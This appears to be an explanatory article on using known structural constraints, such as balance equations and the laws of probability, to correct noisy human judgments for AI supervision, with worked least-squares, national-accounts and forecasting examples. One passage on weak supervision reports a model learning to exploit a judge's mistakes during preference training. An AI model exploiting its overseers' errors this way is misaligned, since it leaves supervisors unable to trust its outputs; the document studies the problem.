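# When known structural constraints make noisy human judgments useful for supervising AI

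## Noisy judgments, hard constraints and the shortage of experts

Developers train language models partly on example answers that people wrote and on people's choices between two candidate answers, and later rely on people to judge how many of the finished model's answers are right. This assumes that people can tell which answers are right. On many tasks they can tell only roughly. A bookkeeper who skims a set of AI-written accounts, for example, will catch some mistakes and miss others, but knows for certain that the accounts must balance. Chemical engineers have used rules of this kind since the early 1960s to correct faulty readings from their plants, and machine learning researchers now use them to train and check models. The open question is how far such rules can make error-prone human judgments good enough to supervise an AI system.

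### Why competent judges are scarce

AI companies already buy expert judgment on a large scale. Mercor, a startup that sells them training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Money doesn't remove the shortage, though, because judges need training too. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project to write exact captions for videos. Preparing the annotators cost more than the annotation itself, which was the main reason the project stopped at about 4,000 videos for its first release. The shortage also affects the answer keys of the tests that developers use to compare models. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for wrong answers in the keys of database-query tests, combines the votes of many unreliable automatic checks because having experts review every item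 would cost too much.

In mathematics, software can check every step of a formal proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with machine-checked proofs. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, found that this left people 55.6 KB of formal statements to read, against 20.6 MB of proof, or about a quarter of one per cent. But the statements contained 218 purpose-made definitions, and someone had to decide whether each one meant what mathematicians mean by the term. For one result, on a conjecture about von Neumann algebras, the reader had to know that specialty and be fluent in the proof language. That result was still in dispute four weeks after publication. In October OpenAI released 722 more AI-written manuscripts at once. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, a polemic against the release, argue that human attention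 cannot keep up with output on this scale.

On some tasks, hiring more experts does not straightforwardly help, because no single expert knows enough to judge the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, observe that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be sure that it is not a heart disease. A judgment of this kind, that a particular answer is wrong, is called a complementary label.

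*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors cannot reliably check themselves. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward modelling uses models trained on human judgments to do part of the judging, and process supervision evaluates each step of a solution. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it too early to rank the three methods for AI agents in real use, though process supervision does well in mathematics, where individual steps have checkable answers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

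Experiments with human judges have had mixed results. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered hard questions better than either the assistant alone or people working unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and suggest that part of the gain may have come from people answering the questions they happened to know and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models answer more questions correctly. In their own two studies, simple oversight protocols gave no overall advantage.

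Most of these methods try to help the judge evaluate an answer better. A constraint instead leaves the judge fewer answers to choose from.

### Noisy judgments and their errors

A *noisy judgment* is a human answer that carries information about the truth but is often wrong. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each try to recall, after leaving a restaurant, what their own dinner cost, service included. Each figure is a noisy judgment. For questions with a fixed list of options, *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on unreliable labels, describes each annotator's noise with a single number β, the probability that the annotator's label matches the truth. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, a β of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a β of 0.6 is weak but usable.

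*Random error* varies independently from one judgment to the next, so it tends to cancel out when many judgments are averaged. For example, Ana remembers €2 too much and Ben €1 too little, for unrelated reasons. *Systematic error* shifts many judgments in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. If all three friends forget the service charge, their figures will all be too low.

The difference is easy to see in a formula. Let *n* people judge the same quantity, with a shared error *b* and independent individual errors of standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of their average is

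b² + σ²/n.

With σ = 10 and b = 5, increasing the number of judges from one to 100 reduces the random error from 10 to 1 but leaves b at 5.

Adding more judges of the same kind would not correct systematic error, which is common in the situations where AI developers want help. In one of the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, participants grew more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that research on making AI safe involves many tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

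### What a constraint adds

A *hard constraint* is a rule that every correct answer must satisfy exactly, and that people know independently of the judgments. In the restaurant example, the constraint is that the three prices must add up to €90, the total on the receipt in Ana's pocket. The *feasible set* contains all the answers that satisfy the constraints. Here it is every combination of three prices that adds up to 90, such as 30, 30 and 30, or 45, 25 and 20.

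The friends recall prices of €35, €30 and €31, which add up to €96, but the receipt total is €90. The *residual*, the amount by which a set of judgments violates a constraint, is €6. *Redundancy* is the extent to which the constraints let us predict some judgments from others. Given the total, any two prices determine the third, so Chloe's memory is a check on the other two. If Chloe remembers nothing, we can still calculate the price of her dinner (€25) from the total and the other two prices, but there is no residual, so we can't detect a mistake this way.

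The residual is useful because it measures error without anyone knowing the truth. Write each judgment as *yᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *eᵢ*, a true price plus an error. The true prices add up to 90, so

r = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃) − 90 = e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

The unknown prices have dropped out, leaving only the sum of the errors, so errors that offset each other go unnoticed. If Ana's figure is €5 too high and Ben's is €5 too low, the residual is zero. The residual also reveals only some systematic errors. A forgotten service charge shows up because it lowers every figure, but a shared belief that fish costs more than it does and pasta less can raise some figures and lower others without changing the total.

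More rules help if they are independent. If *n* quantities satisfy *m* independent linear equations and every quantity is judged, there are *m* residuals and the feasible set has *n* − *m* dimensions. The residuals do not detect errors along those dimensions, where the judgments themselves are the only source of information.

### Preferences, priors and incentives

A soft preference ranks answers without excluding any. A company may want its chatbot to be brief, but a long answer can still be correct. Engineers blur the distinction between soft preferences and hard rules somewhat when they train a model with a penalty for breaking a hard rule, since the trained model may still break it occasionally. But the penalty only helps enforce the rule, and a correct answer still has to satisfy it exactly.

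A statistical prior describes how likely each answer is before anyone looks at the case. "Main courses here cost between €20 and €35" is a prior if it describes what usually happens, and a €60 lobster does not contradict it. Enough evidence should overturn a prior, but vague recollections should not overturn the receipt, however many there are. A large residual is still a good reason to check that Ana has the right receipt.

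Incentives for honest reporting aim to change how judges answer. The video-captioning project paid a $5 bonus when all of an annotator's tasks reached 90 per cent accuracy, and Recchia and colleagues also tested pay tied to the quality of answers. Such payments may improve the judgments, but they don't narrow the set of possible answers as structural constraints do. An accuracy bonus also requires an expert who can establish the correct answer for at least a sample of tasks, and such experts are scarce.

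### Kinds of constraint and their uses

The constraints that matter most for supervising AI are of a few familiar kinds.

| Kind of constraint | Everyday rule | Judgments that break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance equation | The shares of a bill add up to the total | €35, €30 and €31 on a bill of €90 |
| Laws of probability | The chances of rain and of no rain add up to 1 | 70% for rain, 40% for no rain |
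| Ordering and tournament rules | A final has one winner; height puts people in a single order | Ana taller than Ben, Ben taller than Chloe, Chloe taller than Ana |
| Exactly one correct answer | One suspect's key opened the door | "It was B's key" and "it was D's key" |
| Logical relations between labels | Every poodle is a dog | "Poodle: yes. Dog: no." |

Constraints vary widely in how much they exclude. Four options, each marked true or false, allow 16 patterns, and the rule that exactly one option is correct leaves 4. Comparing every pair among five people by height takes ten comparisons. Ignoring ties, these can come out in 1,024 ways, but only 120 correspond to an actual order. The poodle rule removes only one pattern out of four, so it settles little on its own.

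Identifying which rules are hard constraints also takes care. Heights must form an order, but match results can form a cycle. Ana can beat Ben, Ben can beat Chloe and Chloe can beat Ana, even if every score is reported correctly. "Each final has one winner" is a hard constraint on results, while "the better player wins" is a guess about how results come about.

An analyst can use a constraint to correct noisy judgments by replacing the raw figures with nearby figures that satisfy it. For quantities that must balance, the classical method is least-squares adjustment, which restores the balance with the smallest sum of squared changes. A developer can also use a constraint in training by penalising a model whenever its outputs violate it, which provides a training signal even on examples that no person has labelled.

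Developers can also use a constraint to check a finished answer. They compute the residual and, if it is too large, reject the answer or pass it to a person. This check takes little work and needs no human opinion of the answer. It can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right, since a set of accounts can balance and still describe sales that never happened. Similarly, in the machine-checked proofs, the software verified only that each conclusion followed from the definitions, not that the definitions were the right ones.

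### Unreliable supervision without constraints

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (ICLR 2025), Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt show what can happen when a model learns from weak judgments without such a rule. They tested a standard two-stage recipe. Supervised fine-tuning first trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) then shifts it towards whichever of two answers a judge prefers.

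In most of the experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable human. It wrote the example answers and made the comparisons for a larger model, on school mathematics problems, database queries and instructions that included unsafe requests. After fine-tuning on the example answers, the larger model did better than its supervisor on every task, though much worse than when it learned from correct examples. DPO on the comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. On the mathematics problems, DPO did improve the model when the researchers substituted a judge that always picked the better answer.

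Their explanation concerns DPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the judge's influence. With a weak penalty, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and with a strong one, it could not move far enough to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the bad examples. Ye and colleagues' method instead asks the judge whether a model-written answer should replace an existing example, replaces at most 15 per cent of the examples per round in these simulations, and retrains the model from scratch. It beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Replacing examples without asking the judge made performance worse, so even these poor judgments contained usable information.

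The researchers then repeated the comparison with people. Online workers wrote 1,000 example answers, with one to two minutes for each, and had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. This time DPO did improve the model. With a weak penalty, the model improved quickly and then little further, and with a strong penalty it improved slowly. Replacing examples still worked better. The researchers suspect that comparing two answers stayed fairly easy for the workers even in a hurry. DPO failed outright only when small models stood in for people, and it may or may not fail with people who lack the expertise for a task rather than just the time.

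Ye and colleagues also note that errors in this setting tend to be systematic because they come from faulty reasoning or social bias. They add that methods built for random mislabelling may therefore not help much. Neither of the training methods they compared used a rule that a correct answer must obey, so the judge's verdicts were the only guide to which answers were wrong.

A hard constraint rules out some possible answers before anyone judges them, so weak judgments need only be good enough to choose among the rest.

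## Quantities that must balance

When equations tie the quantities together, least-squares adjustment can find the set of figures that satisfies the equations and is nearest to the original estimates. Mathematicians call this *projection* onto the feasible set. The analyst needs only the equations and a rough idea of how reliable each figure is.

### The adjustment formula

Suppose managers judge the revenues of a company's three divisions at 50, 30 and 30 million, and the audited total is 100 million. The residual is 10. The analyst looks for three figures that add up to 100 and stay as close as possible to the managers' figures, where changing a reliable figure counts as more costly than changing an unreliable one. In general, the task is to find the x* that minimises

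(x* − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x* − x), subject to Ax* = b,

and the solution is

x* = x − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹(Ax − b).

Here x is the column of judged figures and x* the column of adjusted ones. Each row of A holds the coefficients of one equation, and b holds the known values on the right-hand side. For the three divisions, A is the single row (1, 1, 1) and b is 100. V is a square table whose diagonal holds the variance of each figure's random error and whose other entries measure how the errors of two figures vary together (zero if they are independent). ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of a reciprocal.

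The last bracket, Ax − b, is the residual. AVAᵀ is the variance the residual would have from random error alone. VAᵀ determines how much of the correction is applied to each figure. With independent errors and a single total, each figure's share of the residual is its variance divided by the sum of the variances.

If the three managers are equally reliable, each figure falls by a third of the residual, or 3.33, to 46.67, 26.67 and 26.67. If the first manager is less reliable, with a variance of 16 against 4 for each of the others, the variances sum to 24. The first figure then falls by 16/24 of the residual and the others by 4/24 each, to 43.33, 28.33 and 28.33. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 would give the same answer, so the analyst needs to know how reliable the managers are relative to one another, but not how large their errors are.

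### Why the adjusted figures are closer to the truth

Call the true figures t, and let p be the point of the feasible set nearest to the judged figures x, with ordinary unweighted distance. Suppose the feasible set contains the truth and is *convex*, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear equations always define a convex set, and it stays convex if the analyst adds limits such as "no revenue is negative". Then p is at least as close to the truth as x is:

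1. Both p and t are in the set, so every point p + s(t − p), with s between 0 and 1, is in it too.
2. None of these points is closer to x than p is. Writing out the squared distances and dividing by s gives 2(x − p)·(t − p) ≤ s|t − p|².
3. This holds however small s is, so (x − p)·(t − p) ≤ 0. In the triangle formed by x, p and t, the angle at p is therefore at least a right angle.
4. It follows that |x − t|² = |x − p|² + |p − t|² − 2(x − p)·(t − p) ≥ |x − p|² + |p − t|².

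The squared error falls by at least the square of the adjustment, and by exactly that amount if the constraints are linear equations. The proof makes no assumption about where the errors came from, so it covers systematic as well as random error. It holds for each set of figures, not just on average.

The adjustment can make individual figures less accurate. If the true revenues are 50, 25 and 25, equal-weight adjustment adds an error of 3.33 to the first figure, which had been correct. The other two errors shrink from 5 to 1.67 each, and the total squared error falls from 50 to 16.7.

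With weights, the guarantee applies to a weighted distance in which each squared error is divided by its variance. With variances of 16, 4 and 4 and the same true revenues, the squared weighted distance falls from 12.5 to 8.3. But the ordinary squared error rises from 50 to 66.7, because the first manager's estimate, which was treated as the least reliable, happened to be right.

Curved constraints can break the guarantee even with equal weights. Suppose the answer must lie on a circle of radius 1, the truth is the leftmost point, and the estimate is just to the right of the centre. The nearest point on the circle is the rightmost one, which is almost twice as far from the truth as the estimate. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, proved that projection onto a surface that curves the same way throughout still reduces error if the surface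 bends away from the estimate. But good forecasts often fall on the other side. Take two quantities, the second always the square of the first, and forecast each by its past average. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the pair of forecasts lies inside the curve, where the theorem doesn't apply.

### How much error the equations remove

If the *n* judged figures have independent errors with mean zero and the same variance σ², their expected total squared error is *n*σ². When the figures must satisfy *k* independent equations, we can choose perpendicular axes so that *k* of them point straight out of the feasible set and the other *n* − *k* lie along it. The error along each new axis still has variance σ², because rotating the axes does not change the variance. Projection removes the *k* components that point out of the set and leaves the others unchanged,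 so the expected total squared error falls to (*n* − *k*)σ².

With one known total, this is a reduction of a third for three divisions but only 2 per cent for 50. Large gains require almost as many equations as unknowns.

Well-chosen weights reduce the error further when some judges are more reliable than others. If the true variances are 16, 4 and 4, the total expected squared error is 24 before adjustment, 16 after an equal-weight adjustment and 12 after a weighted one. The equal-weight adjustment does not make the two more reliable figures any more accurate on average.

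Errors that cancel within every equation remain, because they leave no residual. To detect them, the analyst needs an equation that contains one of the wrong figures without the other. Suppose the true revenues are 45, 35 and 20, and the managers' figures are 50, 30 and 20. The errors of +5 and −5 cancel in the total. But if a separate record shows that the first and third divisions together earned 65, the managers' figures for those two add up to 70, which is 5 too high.

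### National accounts

Physical scientists were already adjusting measurements by least squares in the nineteenth century, and economists took up the method during the Second World War to estimate national income. Statisticians can calculate a country's gross domestic product (GDP) from spending, income or production. The three results should be equal, but they usually differ because they come from different surveys and records. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) proposed reconciling such figures by weighted least squares. The computers of the time could not handle the calculations, according to the commentary *Balancing the National Accounts*. *A Balanced System of National Accounts for the United Kingdom* (Barker, van der Ploeg and Weale, 1984) later applied the method to 262 accounts of the UK economy for 1975.

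The equations in national accounts are certain because they follow from definitions, but economists have mostly relied on human judgment to estimate the variances. One widely used British source sorted figures into three classes, with margins of error below 3 per cent, from 3 to 10 per cent, and above 10 per cent. Britain's Central Statistical Office later asked the people who compiled each figure for a range that had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. But Egginton (1990) points out in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts* that some compilers are more pessimistic than others, which distorts the relative weights.

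Since nobody knows the true national accounts, Egginton tested the method on simulated ones. Egginton started from simplified UK accounts that balanced exactly, added errors, balanced the accounts again and compared the results with the original, repeating this 500 times. The random errors had a standard deviation of 5 per cent of each item's average. To test judged weights, Egginton assumed that the analysts knew the variances of these errors, but called this highly unlikely in practice.

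When the errors were purely random, balancing cut the standard deviation of GDP at current prices from £3,469 million to about £1,730 million. Averaging two independent measures of GDP would have cut it only to about £2,450 million, so the other accounting rules also helped considerably. The standard deviation fell in 35 of 43 comparisons, and any increases were small. The weights did not have to be exact. When Egginton doubled the assumed error of one GDP measure, the standard deviation of that measure after balancing rose only to about £1,750 million. But balancing increased the standard deviation of 70 per cent of the variables when analysts used much worse weights, based on variances inferred from how far each series deviated from its trend.

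Egginton also gave each item a bias. For every extra £1 million of bias, the average error after balancing rose by £0.97 million to £1.03 million, so balancing removed practically none of the bias. This is consistent with the projection guarantee, which rules out an increase in weighted distance but doesn't ensure a useful reduction. The simulation had only 13 equations for 64 variables, so a bias could lie in many directions without violating any of them.

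Statistics Sweden tried the 1942 method on the national accounts for 2014 while its staff compiled them in the usual way, which includes about two months of manual balancing. *Uncertainty and automatic balancing of national accounts with a Swedish application* describes the trial, in which a computer balanced about 4,600 variables in under a second. Finding the weights took far more work, because the researchers had to collect sampling errors from dozens of surveys and ask a panel of specialists to judge the other errors, such as those caused by non-response or faulty processing. For the total output of wholesale trade, the sampling error was 0.2 per cent, and the panel's judgments raised the overall uncertainty to 0.7 per cent.

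The estimated uncertainties conflicted with the staff's habits. Late in the process, the staff mainly adjusted the figures for gross output and for the goods and services that firms use up in production, which were considered unreliable by convention. According to the new estimates, each industry's total for goods and services used up was fairly reliable, and household consumption and exports needed larger adjustments. There is no true GDP figure to show which approach was more accurate.

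The trial also showed how errors can cancel. On 2 June 2016, total supply exceeded total use by only 1,731 million kronor. By 20 June, total use exceeded total supply by 4,548 million, even though the staff had reduced the gaps for individual products. The gap in early June was evidently small because larger gaps had offset each other.

### Tracing a residual to one bad figure

Engineers in chemical plants call the method data reconciliation, and their equations come from conservation of mass and energy. Whatever flows into a pipe junction must flow out, but the flow meters rarely agree exactly. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) presents the calculation for water and steam networks, using the same weighted least squares that economists use. The calculation is meant for small random errors. A drifting meter or a broken sensor produces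 a *gross error*, and the adjustment spreads part of that error over the readings that were right. To prevent this, *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) recommends finding and removing gross errors during reconciliation. All the methods for doing so use statistical tests and need redundant measurements.

The basic test asks whether random error could plausibly have produced the residual. Write r for the residuals, Ax − b, and compute

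T = rᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹r.

If the errors are random and normally distributed, T follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. For the three divisions with variances of 16, 4 and 4, T is 10²/24, or 4.17. With one equation, random error produces a value above 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the analyst has some reason to suspect a mistake. But the analyst can't tell from the residual which figure is wrong, since an error of 10 in any of the three would have produced it.

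Tracing the mistake takes several overlapping equations. Suppose a company knows its revenue for each division and for each half-year, and managers have judged the four figures inside the table:

| | First half | Second half | Known total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| South | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Known total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The judgments for North add up to 10 too much, as do those for the first half. The other row and column balance. A single error of 10 in North's first-half figure explains both discrepancies, and any other explanation needs at least three errors. If the analyst adjusted the table without checking, assuming equal variances, North's first-half figure would fall from 40 to 32.5 and each of the other figures would move by 2.5, although those others may all have been right.

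To find the suspect by calculation, the analyst works out how much T would fall if each figure in turn were discarded. With S short for AVAᵀ and a for the figure's column in A, the fall is

(aᵀS⁻¹r)² / (aᵀS⁻¹a).

If every figure in the table has a variance of 4, T is 18.75, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.81 for three independent equations. Discarding North's first-half figure reduces T to zero, while discarding any other figure reduces it by only 2.08. The analyst can then recalculate North's figure from its row as 50 − 20 = 30, and its column gives the same answer.

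This does not always work. If North's first-half figure and South's second-half figure were both 10 too high, every row and column would be 10 over. Errors of 10 in the other two figures would have the same effect, and the test would give all four figures the same score. The test also cannot distinguish two figures if their columns in A are proportional, because an error in either produces the same pattern of residuals. With only one equation, this is true of every pair. An expert then has to check the figures directly, but has fewer to check if the test has ruled out errors in some of them.

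### Forecasts that must add up

If a retailer forecasts sales separately for each shop, each region and the whole country, the forecasts usually don't add up. Adjusting them so that they do is called *reconciliation*. *Hierarchical learning, forecasting coherent spatio-temporal individual and aggregated building loads* (2023) traces the method back to 1942 and the name to 1988. According to *Forecast Reconciliation* (2023), a review by Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, forecasters now use the method for energy, tourism and population as well as retail.

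*Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) makes explicit that the same formula applies when the total is also an estimate. Only the requirement that the parts add up to the total is certain. Suppose forecasters expect 50, 30 and 30 from three divisions and, separately, 100 from the company, all with equal variances. The division forecasts sum to 110, so there is a residual of 10 to divide equally among the four figures. Each division falls by 2.5, to 47.5, 27.5 and 27.5, and the total rises by 2.5, to 102.5.

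A common version, *minimum trace* reconciliation, estimates V from the errors of past forecasts. If the original forecasts are unbiased and V is correct, it gives the smallest total error variance of any linear adjustment that keeps the forecasts unbiased. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) proves that every such adjustment is a projection. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) shows that the method learns how past errors were related to past failures to add up, and changes new forecasts only where they fail to add up. It therefore doesn't correct errors that cancel out.

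Results on real data are mixed. *The Nixtlaverse* (2026), a paper on a family of open-source forecasting tools, reports that in a test on 42,840 retail series, reconciliation moved error between levels of the hierarchy rather than consistently reducing it. The projection guarantee allows this because it covers only the total squared distance over all series, and the test used absolute errors. *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection* notes that the series with the worst original forecasts improve most, while some others get worse. *A Forecast Combination Framework for Hierarchical and Grouped Time Series Reconciliation* (2026) adds that the adjustments can be hard to interpret, which may be a problem for a shop manager who wants to know why a good forecast got worse.

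Most of this research uses forecasts from statistical models, but Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas (2016), in *The Sum and Its Parts*, studied forecasts made by people. Nearly 600 students looked at past demand for two products and then made 30 forecasts, one period at a time. Some forecast total demand directly. Others forecast demand for each product, with either one person forecasting both or two people working separately on one each, and the researchers added up the results. The table gives the average absolute error in forecasting the total.

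| How demand for the two products moves | Direct forecast of the total | Sum, one person | Sum, two people | Best statistical forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 88.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 70.9 |
| Together | 124.4 | 120.4 | 111.7 | 97.9 |
| In opposite directions | 19.2 | 45.4 | 59.1 | 17.6 |

Adding up product forecasts worked better than forecasting the total directly when demand for the products moved together, and much worse when it moved in opposite directions. With opposite movements, the total hardly changed, so people could forecast it easily, but their product forecasts contained large errors that carried over into the sum. An analyst who reconciled both kinds of forecast would therefore need to weight them very differently in the two situations.

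When demand for the two products moved together, the random part of the summed forecasts had a standard deviation of 66 if one person made both forecasts and 45 if two people did. Kremer and colleagues infer that one person's errors on the two products tended to go in the same direction. For reconciliation, this means the off-diagonal entries of V are not zero. An analyst who assumes one person's judgments are independent will give their sum too much weight.

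In a further experiment, 193 students received the best statistical forecast for each series before entering their own. This helped, but their changes still made the forecasts less accurate. When demand was independent, their average errors were between 87 and 93, depending on the procedure, compared with 80 if they had accepted the supplied forecasts. In the original experiment, some participants could see the total that their product forecasts implied, and earned more if it was accurate. Their error fell from 120.4 to 116.5 when demand moved together and from 45.4 to 39.3 when it moved in opposite directions, but did not fall when demand was independent. When demand moved in opposite directions, their error was still about twice that of people who forecast only the total.

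## Probability judgments that must obey logic

The laws of probability constrain forecasts much as an audited total constrains revenue figures. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent, a supervisor who knows no meteorology can see that the two figures cannot both be right. Projection works here as it does for accounts, but with forecasts researchers can more easily check how much the correction helped, because they can later see whether it rained.

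### Coherent forecasts

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it agrees with the laws of probability and logic. We can test this by listing every possible outcome and looking for one set of probabilities for these outcomes that adds up to 1 and reproduces all the forecasts. Rain and wind allow four outcomes: both, rain only, wind only and neither. Forecasts of 0.6 for rain, 0.5 for wind and 0.3 for both are coherent because giving the four outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, in that order, reproduces all three forecasts.

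Some of the rules are equations, such as the one that makes rain and no rain add up to 1. Others only set limits. If r, w and b are the forecasts for rain, for wind and for both together, they are coherent exactly when

b ≥ 0, b ≤ r, b ≤ w and r + w − b ≤ 1.

The sum in the last limit is the chance that at least one of the two events happens, which cannot exceed 1. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) picture the coherent forecasts for three such events as a tetrahedron, with one face for each limit. Its four corners are the possible outcomes, with a 1 for each event that happens and a 0 for each that doesn't.

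People often break these limits. Even experts commit the *conjunction fallacy*, rating two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone.

### Moving to the nearest coherent set

Osherson and Vardi's *coherent approximation principle* applies least-squares adjustment to forecasts of this kind. The analyst pools the probabilities from all the judges and looks for the coherent set that minimises

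Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²,

where the qᵢ are the judges' probabilities and the pᵢ are the adjusted ones. An event that several judges forecast gets a single adjusted probability. The judges don't all have to answer the same questions, so someone who knows about wind but not about rain can skip the questions about rain.

In the simplest case, one forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. The two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2, so the residual is 0.2. Subtracting half of it from each gives 0.6 and 0.4.

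| | Rain | No rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original forecasts | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Adjusted forecasts | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The squared error falls by 0.02 in either case. Every possible outcome is a coherent set of probabilities, made up of ones and zeros, so the truth always lies in the feasible set. The feasible set is also convex, since a mixture of two coherent sets of probabilities is coherent. The projection guarantee therefore applies, and the squared error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

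As with accounts, the guarantee covers only the total error, so an individual forecast can get worse. If it rains, lowering the forecast for rain from 0.7 to 0.6 has made it less accurate. The gain can also be small, here about 6 per cent of the total error if it rains and 3 per cent if it doesn't.

Averaging the forecasts of several judges may not be enough. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues show why with a three-judge example in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Suppose the events they forecast are rain, wind, and both together.

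| | Rain | Wind | Rain and wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Bob | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chris | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Chris gives wind no chance, but gives rain and wind together a 60 per cent chance. Alice and Bob are coherent, but in the average of all three judges' forecasts, rain and wind together is still more likely than wind. The nearest coherent set of forecasts sets both of those figures to their midpoint and leaves the forecast for rain unchanged. If all three judges had been coherent, the principle would have given the plain average.

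### Working through small groups of events

The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of events grows. Thirty yes-or-no events have more than a billion possible combinations of outcomes, and the straightforward method needs a probability for each. No known method is fast in every case, because detecting incoherence is at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary set of logical statements can all be true together, a standard hard problem in computer science.

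Predd and colleagues get round this by using the fact that people usually forecast fairly simple events. They divide the forecasts into small, overlapping groups, such as an event and its negation, or two events and their conjunction. Their algorithm, a form of *alternating projection*, then works as follows:

1. Take the first group and replace its forecasts with the nearest coherent ones, ignoring all the other groups.
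2. Do the same for the next group, starting from the updated figures.
3. After the last group, go back to the first, and continue until the figures stop changing.

Suppose the forecasts are 0.6 for rain, 0.4 for no rain, 0.9 for wind, and 0.9 for rain and wind together. Rain and no rain already add up to 1, but rain and wind together cannot be likelier than rain, so the algorithm moves those two forecasts to their average, 0.75. Rain and no rain now add up to 1.15, so the algorithm lowers them to 0.675 and 0.325. This puts the forecast for rain below the one for rain and wind together again, but by less than before. As the algorithm repeats the two corrections, the rain forecast moves to 0.7125, then 0.694, and eventually settles at 0.70. Each step is a projection, so it cannot increase the total squared error, whatever the weather turns out to be.

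Working in groups is faster, but coherence within each group does not ensure coherence overall. For example, three events might each have a probability of 0.5, with a zero probability that any two happen together. The probabilities for any two events and their conjunction are coherent, but the full set is not, because the three events exclude one another and their probabilities add up to 1.5. Even when the result is coherent, it may not be the nearest coherent set, because alternating projection is certain to find the nearest point only if all the rules are linear equations. Larger groups capture more of the rules but take longer to process.

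### Five panels of forecasters

Predd and colleagues tested the algorithm on five existing collections of forecasts. Business students had forecast stock performance in the third quarter of 2000, and other students had forecast economic indicators. Two groups of self-declared basketball fans had each forecast events in a Houston Rockets game, and Houston homeowners had answered questions about local house prices and pollution. Each person gave probabilities for 34 randomly chosen events. Ten were simple events, and the other 24 combined two simple events with "and" or "or", sometimes with a "not".

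The researchers knew how every event had turned out and scored the probabilities using the *Brier score*. In the table, this is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| | Stocks | Economy | Basketball, game 1 | Basketball, game 2 | Houston homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of judges | 47 | 31 | 29 | 36 | 17 |
| Original forecasts | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
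| Each judge made coherent | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average of judges | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Pooled and made coherent | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

Pooling the forecasts and making them coherent gave the best score on all five panels. Coherence is mathematically guaranteed not to increase the total squared error, so the experiment's contribution is to measure the gain. On four panels, averaging produced most of the improvement, and coherence lowered the score by only a further 0.005 to 0.015. On the stock forecasts, coherence lowered it more, from 0.286 to 0.245, probably because the stock questions drew on 30 simple events and the others on only 10. Fewer students probably forecast exactly the same stock event, which left fewer forecasts to average, but the logical rules could still connect forecasts of different events.

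As a baseline, answering 0.5 to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The original stock and housing forecasts were worse than that, and the pooled, coherent stock forecasts were only slightly better.

The researchers therefore also measured *slope*, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Always answering 0.5 gives a slope of zero. The students' original stock forecasts had a slope of 0.064, so they contained some information. Making each judge's forecasts coherent raised the slope on all five panels, including to 0.109 for stocks. Pooling the judges raised it slightly further for stocks, to 0.114, but lowered it on the other four panels. For the economic forecasts, it returned to its original value of 0.153. Projection does not guarantee a higher slope, and someone who mainly wants to tell likely events from unlikely ones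 may do better with individually corrected forecasts than with pooled ones.

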